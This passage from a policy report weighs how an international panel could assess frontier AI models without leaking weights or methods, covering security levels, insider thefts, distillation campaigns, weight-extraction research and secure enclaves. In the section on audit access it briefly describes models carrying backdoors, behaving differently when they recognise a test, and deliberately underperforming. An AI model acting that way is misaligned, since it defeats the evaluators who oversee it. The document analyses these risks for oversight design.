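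An invitation to a panel would similarly reveal information. If a company asked the panel to look only at its hacking tests, every member would draw a conclusion about the model's hacking ability before seeing any results. The panel could reduce this problem by asking all developers for the same tests on a fixed timetable, so that a request or a visit no longer revealed anything. It would still have to control what members told one another and their governments afterwards.

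Guest and Williams did not analyze the risk that attending a dialogue may make someone an easier target for spies. Their list covers which topics are safe to put on an agenda, but doesn't address security at the meeting itself, such as whether it is safe to bring a laptop.

### How much security would stop a spy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to stop different kinds of thief from stealing model weights. It defines five levels of attacker and a matching level of security for each. It also identifies 38 distinct routes of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

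The updated framework covers algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July, consulted 20 experts and kept the five levels, but changed the measures:

| Level | Attacker the security should stop | Scale of the attack | Some measures added for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
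| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks, need-to-know sharing |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Formal compartments, no personal devices |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places |
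| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work, cleared staff, living quarters on site |

Even at level 5, the RAND researchers say only that one could plausibly claim to stop most attacks.

The 2026 list has 44 routes, six of them new. The new routes are suited to stealing secrets that people can see, hear or remember, such as by drawing information out of somebody in conversation, approaching former employees, watching a building from outside, or reading a screen over a person's shoulder. The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning spies who work through people. They rated some routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

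A panel with members from rival states would have to plan for at least level 4, since people fear ordinary operations by state agencies. The UN panel's members are scattered and work mostly online, which is close to the opposite of what level 4 requires. The panel would have to fundamentally change how it operates to hold a developer's algorithmic secrets at that level. It could instead send a few members to view the secrets at premises that already meet the standard, and leave the material there.

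Developers may fall well short of the standard themselves, and a company with level 2 security would have little basis for requiring level 5 of its visitors. Many of the roughly 50 experts who met in Washington in July 2025 thought that leading AI companies protected their weights more like universities or start-ups than like organizations that guard national secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026).

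The experts disagreed about whether expensive physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals, were worthwhile. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it, while those with a background in intelligence mostly thought the measures essential against states. A developer advised by the intelligence group would therefore refuse panel visits that one advised by the cybersecurity group might allow.

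### The size of a secret

Weights are much larger than most other secrets, and this makes them easier to protect. Take a model with a trillion weights and suppose that each takes up one byte of storage. The file is then 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. At one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second, copying it takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. The sizes of the other secrets here are rough assumptions:

| Secret | Size | Time to copy at 1 megabyte a second |
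|---|---|---|
| Trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| Trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| Training software, 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds |
| Test report, 20 pages | 60 kilobytes | 0.06 seconds |
| Training method or test result, one sentence | 150 bytes | 0.00015 seconds |

A developer can make a model's weights harder to steal by strictly limiting how much data leaves its systems. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 1,000 days at one gigabyte a day, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The developer must also keep removable storage out of the room where visitors work, since a terabyte fits on a memory card. With both precautions, a visitor could run tests on the weights for a week and have little chance of taking them away. The data limit doesn't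 prevent distillation, which copies what a model can do without copying its weights, so the developer also has to restrict the number of queries.

Limits on copying protect weights, but the same limit does not protect a test report, which would use up 0.006% of the first day's allowance, or an idea that a visitor can remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the value of an idea has little to do with its size. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, was among the most valuable ideas in the field, and the experts they consulted thought that somebody could have given it away in a chat at a party.

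A visitor could not memorise 50,000 lines of training software, but an expert might remember the three choices that made it work. Many ideas lose their value as competitors find them independently, so a developer could wait until a training method was no longer new before showing it to a panel. Waiting helps less with findings about hazardous capabilities, because working instructions for an attack stay dangerous until somebody fixes the weakness they exploit.

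The main protection for ideas that can't wait is to show them to fewer people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and make it their central principle. It means dividing information so that each person sees only the part they need. Suppose each person who reads a test report has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it, independently of the others. The probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, if all 40 members of the UN panel read it, and about 3% if only three do. With q at 0.30, as in the earlier example, the added risk falls from 0.23 to 0.02.

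Some members would be more likely to leak than others, so which members see the evidence would matter as much as how many do. A developer would prefer three people from friendly countries. The other 37 members would then have to accept conclusions without seeing the evidence, and those from rival states would have the least reason to do so.

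## Recorded thefts and leaks of AI secrets

Hurel and colleagues conceded that some of the threats they rated were hypothetical. Court files, company statements and press reports show which have already happened. Most public cases come from the US, and most involve people or companies that had no part in assessing models.

### Insiders

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who joined Google in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres. According to the indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. This simple method got past Google's software for stopping confidential data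 from leaving. During the same period, a young Chinese technology company offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he spent almost five months in China, where he helped it look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company there.

Google discovered Ding's uploads more than 19 months after the first one, and only after he had resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days after his resignation, its officials learned that he had appeared as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). They checked surveillance footage, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, and then searched his network history and found the uploads.

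A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. A second indictment, in February 2025, raised the total to 14 counts, seven of them for economic espionage, which means theft meant to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These are algorithmic secrets in a broad sense, and the department lists no model weights among them.

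On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He was also fined, but sources differ on the amount. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*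 (2026) gives $2,500. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The Ding case is a limited guide to the risk from panels, because a visiting expert would not have a year to copy files or a job that explained why he was opening them. It does suggest that a developer should not rely on leak-detection software to police visitors, since Ding got past Google's even though the judge thought him disorganised. His prison sentence was also short for a theft that prosecutors presented as a threat to national security. If the threat of prison is a weak deterrent for an employee, it would be weaker still for a UN panel member who might have immunity.

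The second, more recent case has not yet gone to trial. On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that somebody had planted it two days earlier. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in the room. Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

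Prosecutors have not explained why the former OpenAI employee wanted the recordings. They say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the US the day after his arrest, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). His lawyers reply that he had booked the family's tickets for a paternity leave more than two weeks before he allegedly planted the bug, and that he was about to become an American citizen. Prosecutors later added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). A court released him on a $1 million bond, but prosecutors asked it to revoke the bond in late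 November, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

If the charge is true, this case matters more for panels than Ding's does, because the method needs only a few minutes alone in a room. Company leaders used that room to meet government officials, and a developer might receive a delegation in a similar one. The device would also have picked up conversations about subjects that nobody had agreed to show a visitor. Saudi Arabia is a US partner, so a rule excluding only Chinese and Russian experts would not have stopped someone working for the Saudi government.

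A third case involves two American companies, xAI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who had intended to join OpenAI, and in September 2025 it separately sued OpenAI over the alleged theft of confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had moved there around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed a revised version for good because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither ruling settled whether Li took secrets. The FBI was still investigating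 him in February, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*.

### Hackers, outside researchers and contractors

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

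The best-known leak of model weights happened after Meta shared them with outside researchers. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry who applied individually and accepted a non-commercial licence. One of Meta's stated reasons was to help outsiders study problems such as bias and toxic output. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then download them, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect.

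The damage was modest, because LLaMA was not the most capable model of its time, and Meta itself published the weights of its successor that July. But the leak shows how small individual risks add up when many people hold a copy, as with the 40 readers of a test report. If 1,000 researchers each had an independent chance of one in 1,000 of passing the file on (these figures are also invented), the probability of a leak would be about 63%. Vetting each applicant more carefully helps, but a developer reduces the risk much more by keeping the file and letting researchers use the model remotely.

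A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024, when it appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies where a file came from. A watermark can deter people who fear being identified, but it doesn't help recover a file after a leak.

The case closest to a leak through an assessor came in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. One member had permission to use Anthropic's systems from contract work evaluating its models, and the group had guessed the new model's online address. Anthropic said that it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and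 had no evidence that its own systems were affected. On this account, the group gained shallow access to the model but took no weights or training secrets. This is the kind of risk Hurel and colleagues warned about when they discussed testers' logins.

No government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, or independent safety-testing organisation is publicly known to have leaked a developer's secrets.

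### Distillation

Companies have reported much larger losses through their ordinary products. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and it repeated the accusation to a US congressional committee in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google has described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, but it did not name those responsible.

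The most thorough public analysis is *Adversarial Distillation*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against the practice. It describes four uses for the stolen answers. A developer can train its model on the answers or on the reasoning behind them. It can also use the American model to clean its training data or to grade its own model's attempts at hard problems. In each case, much of the computation runs on the American company's hardware, which is valuable to Chinese developers because export controls limit the chips they can buy.

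The campaigns are hard to stop because they look like ordinary business. The operators of one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that a company closed. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A developer can watch for odd prompts, false identities, suspicious network addresses and unusual volumes, but only on its own service. CNAS points out that cloud companies also sell access to the same models and promise customers not to share prompts and answers with the developer.

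How much the Chinese companies gained is less certain. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges amount to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. It argues that each company's share, if they divided the total equally, would exceed by "orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. But a third of Lambert's total is between 50 billion and 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as much. Nor were the shares equal:

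| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Compared with R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |

The campaign attributed to MiniMax was very large, while the one attributed to DeepSeek was smaller than the data set used for comparison. Undetected campaigns could change this comparison, and a few well-chosen answers may be more useful than many ordinary ones.

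CNAS admits that nobody can directly measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. That would require training the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and outsiders lack both the data and the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation would explain this, but so would developers concentrating on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS relies partly on the argument that competitive companies would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help, and on remarks by Chinese researchers, one of whom urged the country's AI companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it does not show by how much.

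DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. When Nature published its paper on R1 in September 2025, the company told reviewers that the model had not learned by copying reasoning produced by OpenAI's models, but accepted that its training data, taken from the web, would have included text written by other companies' AI. In April 2026, Chinese officials called the White House's accusation of industrial-scale distillation groundless. Neither reply addresses Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges. Distillation is a normal technique that many developers use with permission, and answers sold to customers are hardly secret, so these campaigns are closer to large-scale breach of contract than to stealing a file.

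A panel would add very little to the risk of distillation for any model already on sale. If all 40 members of the UN panel sent 50 prompts a day for ten days, that would be 20,000 prompts, about an eighth of DeepSeek's total and 0.1% of the three companies' combined total. The developer would know who each user was and could read every prompt. The panel could add more risk if it had access to an unreleased model, because its accounts might be among the few outside the company. The same is true of access to a model's raw reasoning, which many American developers hide from customers to make distillation harder. Assessors increasingly want to see this reasoning, and a developer could let the panel read it on a screen and cap the number of prompts.

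### Counting the cases

These cases can be sorted by the access that made them possible:

| Route | Cases | What got out, or allegedly did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 (Google, OpenAI, xAI) | Chip and software designs, conversations, source code | An investor conference, a search of a room, a lawsuit |
| Hackers | 1 (OpenAI) | Discussions of technology | Press report more than a year later |
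| Release to researchers | 1 (Meta) | Weights | Public download link |
| Customer with early access | 1 (Mistral) | Weights | Public upload |
| Contractor | 1 (Anthropic) | Use of a restricted model | Press report |
| Government institutes and independent testers | 0 | – | – |
| Distillation | At least 5 campaigns (Anthropic 3, Google 1, OpenAI 1) | Model outputs | Monitoring by the developers |

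Excluding distillation, two of the seven cases began with access related to assessment. Meta gave out LLaMA for many kinds of research, including work on its flaws, and the contractor had been evaluating Anthropic's models. Neither leak is known to have involved a government. In both, the developer made a mistake that a panel's host could avoid. Meta sent out copies of the weights, and Anthropic's restricted model could be reached with a login issued for other work. Employees account for more of the cases than any other group, and all three employees already had far more access than a panel would need.

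The record does not show that assessors are safe, because it is biased in two ways. First, successful espionage rarely becomes public. A successful spy leaves the victim unaware, and a company that does find out may keep it quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. Ding might have escaped notice if he had avoided the conference in Beijing. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless thieves. Second, they come mostly from American courts and companies, which are unlikely to mention any thefts by American agencies from Chinese developers.

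The second bias is that very few foreign experts have ever had deep access, so few could have leaked anything. Suppose each visit by a panel has the same probability p of causing a leak. The probability of n visits without a leak is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After ten clean visits, meaning visits with no known leak, p could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no leak. By the same standard, a developer would need about 150 clean visits to rule out a rate above 2%, the value of r in the earlier examples, or about 300 if only half of all leaks were ever discovered. No panel has made such a visit, so the absence of leaks by panels is not evidence that they are safe.

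The record is more useful for estimating q, the chance that a secret gets out anyway. It shows that employees steal, defences fail and rivals will go to great lengths to obtain a model's capabilities. It includes no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state. Either such thefts are still difficult or nobody has reported them, and a developer would estimate a much lower q in the first case than in the second.

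### What a stolen secret is worth

The best Chinese models with published weights trail the best American ones by a few months. This gap can be seen as making theft less serious, since a rival would soon have had the stolen secret anyway, or more serious, since those months are the whole American advantage.

If a rival is L months behind and needs d months to put a stolen secret to use, the theft brings it forward by L − d months, or not at all if d is longer than L. With a delay of three months, a rival eight months behind gains five months, while one four months behind gains only one. This supports the first view, that the closer the rival already is, the less it gains.

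But the harm depends on what the leader would have done with the time. A short lead matters most when it is just long enough to finish something important. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and that the companies responsible need six months to fix them. If the rival is eight months behind, the companies finish the repairs two months before it has a similar model. If it steals the weights and has them running after three months, it can attack unrepaired software for the next three. If the rival were only four months behind, it would have two months of such attacks even without the theft, and stealing the weights would add one more.

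The harm from a theft also depends on the type of secret. Stolen weights lose their value once the rival has built an equally good model. A better training method may stay useful for longer, and it is most valuable to a developer short of chips because it gets more out of each one. A developer's lead over its rivals hardly affects the harm from leaked attack instructions in test results, because criminal groups are not competing to build AI and might never have discovered the instructions otherwise.

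A developer can also use the lead to estimate roughly how long to wait before showing a panel its training methods. If rivals are about eight months behind, they should learn little from nine-month-old methods, unless the developer has found something that nobody else has thought of. The delay would make the panel's work less relevant, since the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

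## Experiments on extracting secrets and on preventing it

Court cases show that secrets leak, but rarely how much a person can learn from a particular kind of access. Some researchers have measured this by trying to extract secrets from models they could only query. Others have built systems that let an outsider test a model while the owner keeps its weights hidden.

### Recovering weights from answers

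In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered weights from commercial models through the interface open to any paying customer. They obtained the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They also spent less than $200 to find the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, meaning how many numbers make up its internal state, and estimated that recovering its full final layer would cost less than $2,000.

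The final layer is a small part of a model. In the largest version of LLaMA, one of the public models on which Carlini and colleagues checked their method, it has about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. They recovered only a transformed version of the layer, and proved that for models of this design the model's answers do not contain enough information to recover the exact layer. Nobody could run a model with what they obtained. A competitor would mainly learn the width, which gives a rough indication of the model's total size.

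Carlini and colleagues disclosed their method to every affected service they knew of, got OpenAI's permission before extracting its weights, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the method harder or more expensive to use.

The weakness came from interfaces that revealed token probabilities (how likely the model was to choose each next token) or let customers adjust them. Assessors have good reason to want these probabilities, because they give a more precise estimate than repeated sampling of how often a model would do something. A panel that asked for them would be asking the developer for access that OpenAI and Google have restricted. The developer could instead calculate the estimates itself and share only the averages, but the panel would then have to trust the calculation.

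### How much distillation transfers

Copying what a model does is easier than recovering its weights. For example, *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports cheap and accurate imitations of OpenAI and Cohere models that convert text into numbers for search engines. The work used only the companies' paid interfaces. Imitating a general-purpose model is a bigger task.

Researchers can compare training with and without a stronger model's help at a small scale, which outsiders cannot do for the Chinese models. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a training method in which a small model consults a stronger one and sees only its answers. After the full training, the small model scored 59.8 on the main test without help. When the researchers removed the consultations and kept the rest of the training, it scored 52.1. The stronger model contributed 7.7 points, which is a real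 gain but a small part of the total. On one of two benchmarks for programming and other computer work, a student with 9 billion weights scored 30.3, close to the 30.6 scored by a model of its generation with 35 billion weights.

Distillation can also transfer dangerous abilities. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one hazardous area of chemistry, distillation closed about 40% of the capability gap between an older open model and an unrestricted frontier model of the time.

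A developer can try to make its answers less instructive to an imitator. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat this as a game between a developer that wants to keep its answers useful and an imitator that chooses which of them to learn from. They show that the developer's best defence has this form:

P′(y) ∝ P(y) · e^(−λv(y))

P(y) is the probability that the undefended model gives the answer y, and P′(y) is the probability after the defence. The value v(y) measures how much an imitator would learn from the answer, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If a model has two equally likely answers, one with v = 1 and the other with v = 0, setting λ = 1 lowers the probability of the first from 50% to 27%.

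Earlier tests of such defences assumed that an imitator would learn equally from every answer. When Allouah and colleagues let it concentrate on the most useful answers, its accuracy against the best existing defences rose by about half. Their own defence made the model take 1.6 times as long to answer school mathematics problems, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. They also found that imitators still improved when they learned from the summaries that commercial developers show in place of the full reasoning. These results all concern mathematics, where answers are easy to mark, so the figures may not carry over to other subjects.

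These defences are poorly suited to a panel because the answers most useful to an imitator are often those with clear reasoning, which an assessor needs to read. If a developer suppressed those answers, the panel would see a different model from the one the developer had built. Capping the number of prompts would harm the assessment less.

### What assessors miss with shallow access

Tighter limits on assessors' access protect secrets but make it easier to overlook a dangerous ability. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument that later work builds on. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an assessor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones will reveal a problem, and will probably miss a backdoor that responds to one odd phrase. The assessor also cannot separate the model from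 the filters around it. If a dangerous request is refused, the refusal may come from a filter that someone who stole the weights would leave out. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues compare what assessors can do with different kinds of access:

| Task | Queries | Queries and token probabilities | Any computation on the model, but no copy | A copy of the weights | Documents and data |
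|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run standard tests and try to break the safeguards by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use token probabilities to search for failures | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examine or alter internal states | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune the model | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check the training data and methods | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Take the model away | No | No | No | Yes | No |

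The third type of access, "de facto white-box", is the most useful for a panel. The assessor can run any measurement on the developer's machines and is prevented only from copying the weights, which is how LLaMA leaked. This access still reveals a great deal about how the model works, so it protects the weights much better than it protects algorithmic secrets.

Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a better defence of shallow access, arguing that queries are the minimum an informative audit needs. Queries work on any model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show how the system would behave for its users.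 That is a good reason to start with them, but it does not help an assessor who suspects the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The choice is wider than it sounds, because access to a model can be shallow in one respect and deep in another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combine model access, information and time into three levels:

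| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, including to versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, and a view of the raw reasoning | System prompt, topics covered in safety training, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning and token probabilities | Also a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days |
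| 3 | Also a full view of internal states | Also full test reports and transcripts, and the make-up of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Outside testers often get less than even the first level provides. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The UN panel's only in-person meeting lasted three days, so it would need to delegate the work, including reading any internal documents, to a few members or hire staff.

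Shallow access can also be dangerous. A model that never refuses is useful to assessors because its failures are more likely to reflect a lack of ability. But a malicious assessor could ask it for help with a cyberattack without any access to its internals.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer the second level without significant security risks. The experts RUSI consulted were more worried about fine-tuning, and their caution is more appropriate for a panel. Charnock and colleagues assume that testers sign confidentiality agreements and work under the developer's controls. They also warn that people who assess several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Some members of the UN panel work for the host's competitors.

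A host can share some information while revealing almost nothing about its methods. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, an American testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own internal results. The value of such an assurance depends on the company's honesty.

Most of the evidence for the third level comes from open models, whose internals anyone can examine. On these models, fine-tuning and tests of internal states have exposed harmful behaviour and deliberate underperformance that queries missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried these methods on closed models. Deep access would therefore probably improve an assessment of a closed frontier model, but no one has publicly measured by how much.

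### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed area inside a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It is meant to provide the benefits of deeper access without the risk of leaks. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements about itself. When the enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data.

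Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one enclave to keep secrets from each other. Applied to a company with an unreleased model and a panel with a secret hacking test, the procedure would go as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave, perhaps on a cloud company's machine, and pays for it. The only special power this gives is the ability to switch the enclave off.
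2. Each side asks the chip for a signed fingerprint of all the software in the enclave. It checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the fingerprint against the software it expects.
3. The company sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, over an encrypted connection. The panel sends in its questions and the code that asks them.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may black out parts of its own, provided that a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
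5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to one or both of them, as agreed.
6. The enclave shuts down and the temporary key disappears.

The panel thus gets evidence that the company cannot read its questions, and the company gets evidence that the panel's code cannot extract the weights. The setup does not prove that the company loaded the right model. The company could substitute a weaker version, and the signed fingerprint of the software would not by itself reveal the switch. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists protection against such substitution as a possible future feature.

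### The pilots

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried testing a model inside an enclave. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019 and whose largest version has only 1.5 billion weights, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. According to Beers and Toner, the run took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave, which then issued certificates showing that it had run only the approved code. Anthropic could read the institute's code but not its questions.

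Neither side had a real secret in that pilot, so Beers and Toner were premature in concluding that developers can no longer use security, privacy or intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. The pilot showed that a government body and a company could agree on a procedure and make the software work. Because it used a public model, it could not show that the enclave would protect a valuable one.

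Trask and colleagues came closer in 2026, using a closed model and closed tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps for its safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in the local context. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or the other participants, published no scores.

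The procedure in these pilots fell short of the design in several ways:

- **Hidden code:** Google could not rewrite all of its proprietary software in time, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list.
- **Google's several roles:** Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.
- **Software that outsiders could not rebuild:** the source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but nobody outside can independently reproduce the exact version in use.
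- **Answers that left the enclave:** AVERI's staff graded the model's answers themselves, so the enclave released the answers and not merely a score.

The last point matters most for findings about hazardous capabilities. An enclave can keep the weights inside, but anything it releases can leak as easily as any other document. A panel could run a grading program inside the enclave and take out only the score, but its members could not then investigate a surprising result and would find it harder to explain their conclusions to governments.

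Model size is another obstacle. The pilots used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such processors just to store its weights at one byte each, or 25 at two bytes each. All the processors and the connections between them would have to be inside the protected area, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work. Speed is less of a problem, since encryption adds less than 5% computing overhead. The slowest part of the pilots was negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, which would presumably take longer with a panel from 37 countries than with one institute.

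The pilots were also limited to prompts and answers. In principle, an enclave could run a measurement on the model's internal states and release only the result, which would give a panel something close to Casper and colleagues' de facto white-box access. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda published in July 2026, still lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research topic.

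### Measuring what a result gives away

An article in Lawfare argues that the US and China could use such techniques to verify an AI treaty without revealing their secrets, because each side would see only the result of an agreed computation. Whether the secrets stay protected depends on how much that result reveals. Nuclear inspections have raised the same problem. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks had kept states from using technical checks on warheads for more than fifty years. The paper proposes measuring a leak by how much the inspector learns, given what the inspector already knew.

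How much a test report reveals depends on what the reader already knows, which the developer cannot tell. Suppose a developer used one of 16 training methods, all equally likely as far as a panel member knows, and the report rules out 12 of them. The member is left with four possibilities and has gained log₂(16/4) = 2 bits of information. A member who had already narrowed the choice to the same four learns nothing. An intelligence service that had narrowed it to a different set of four, only one of which is among the four in the report, now knows the exact method.

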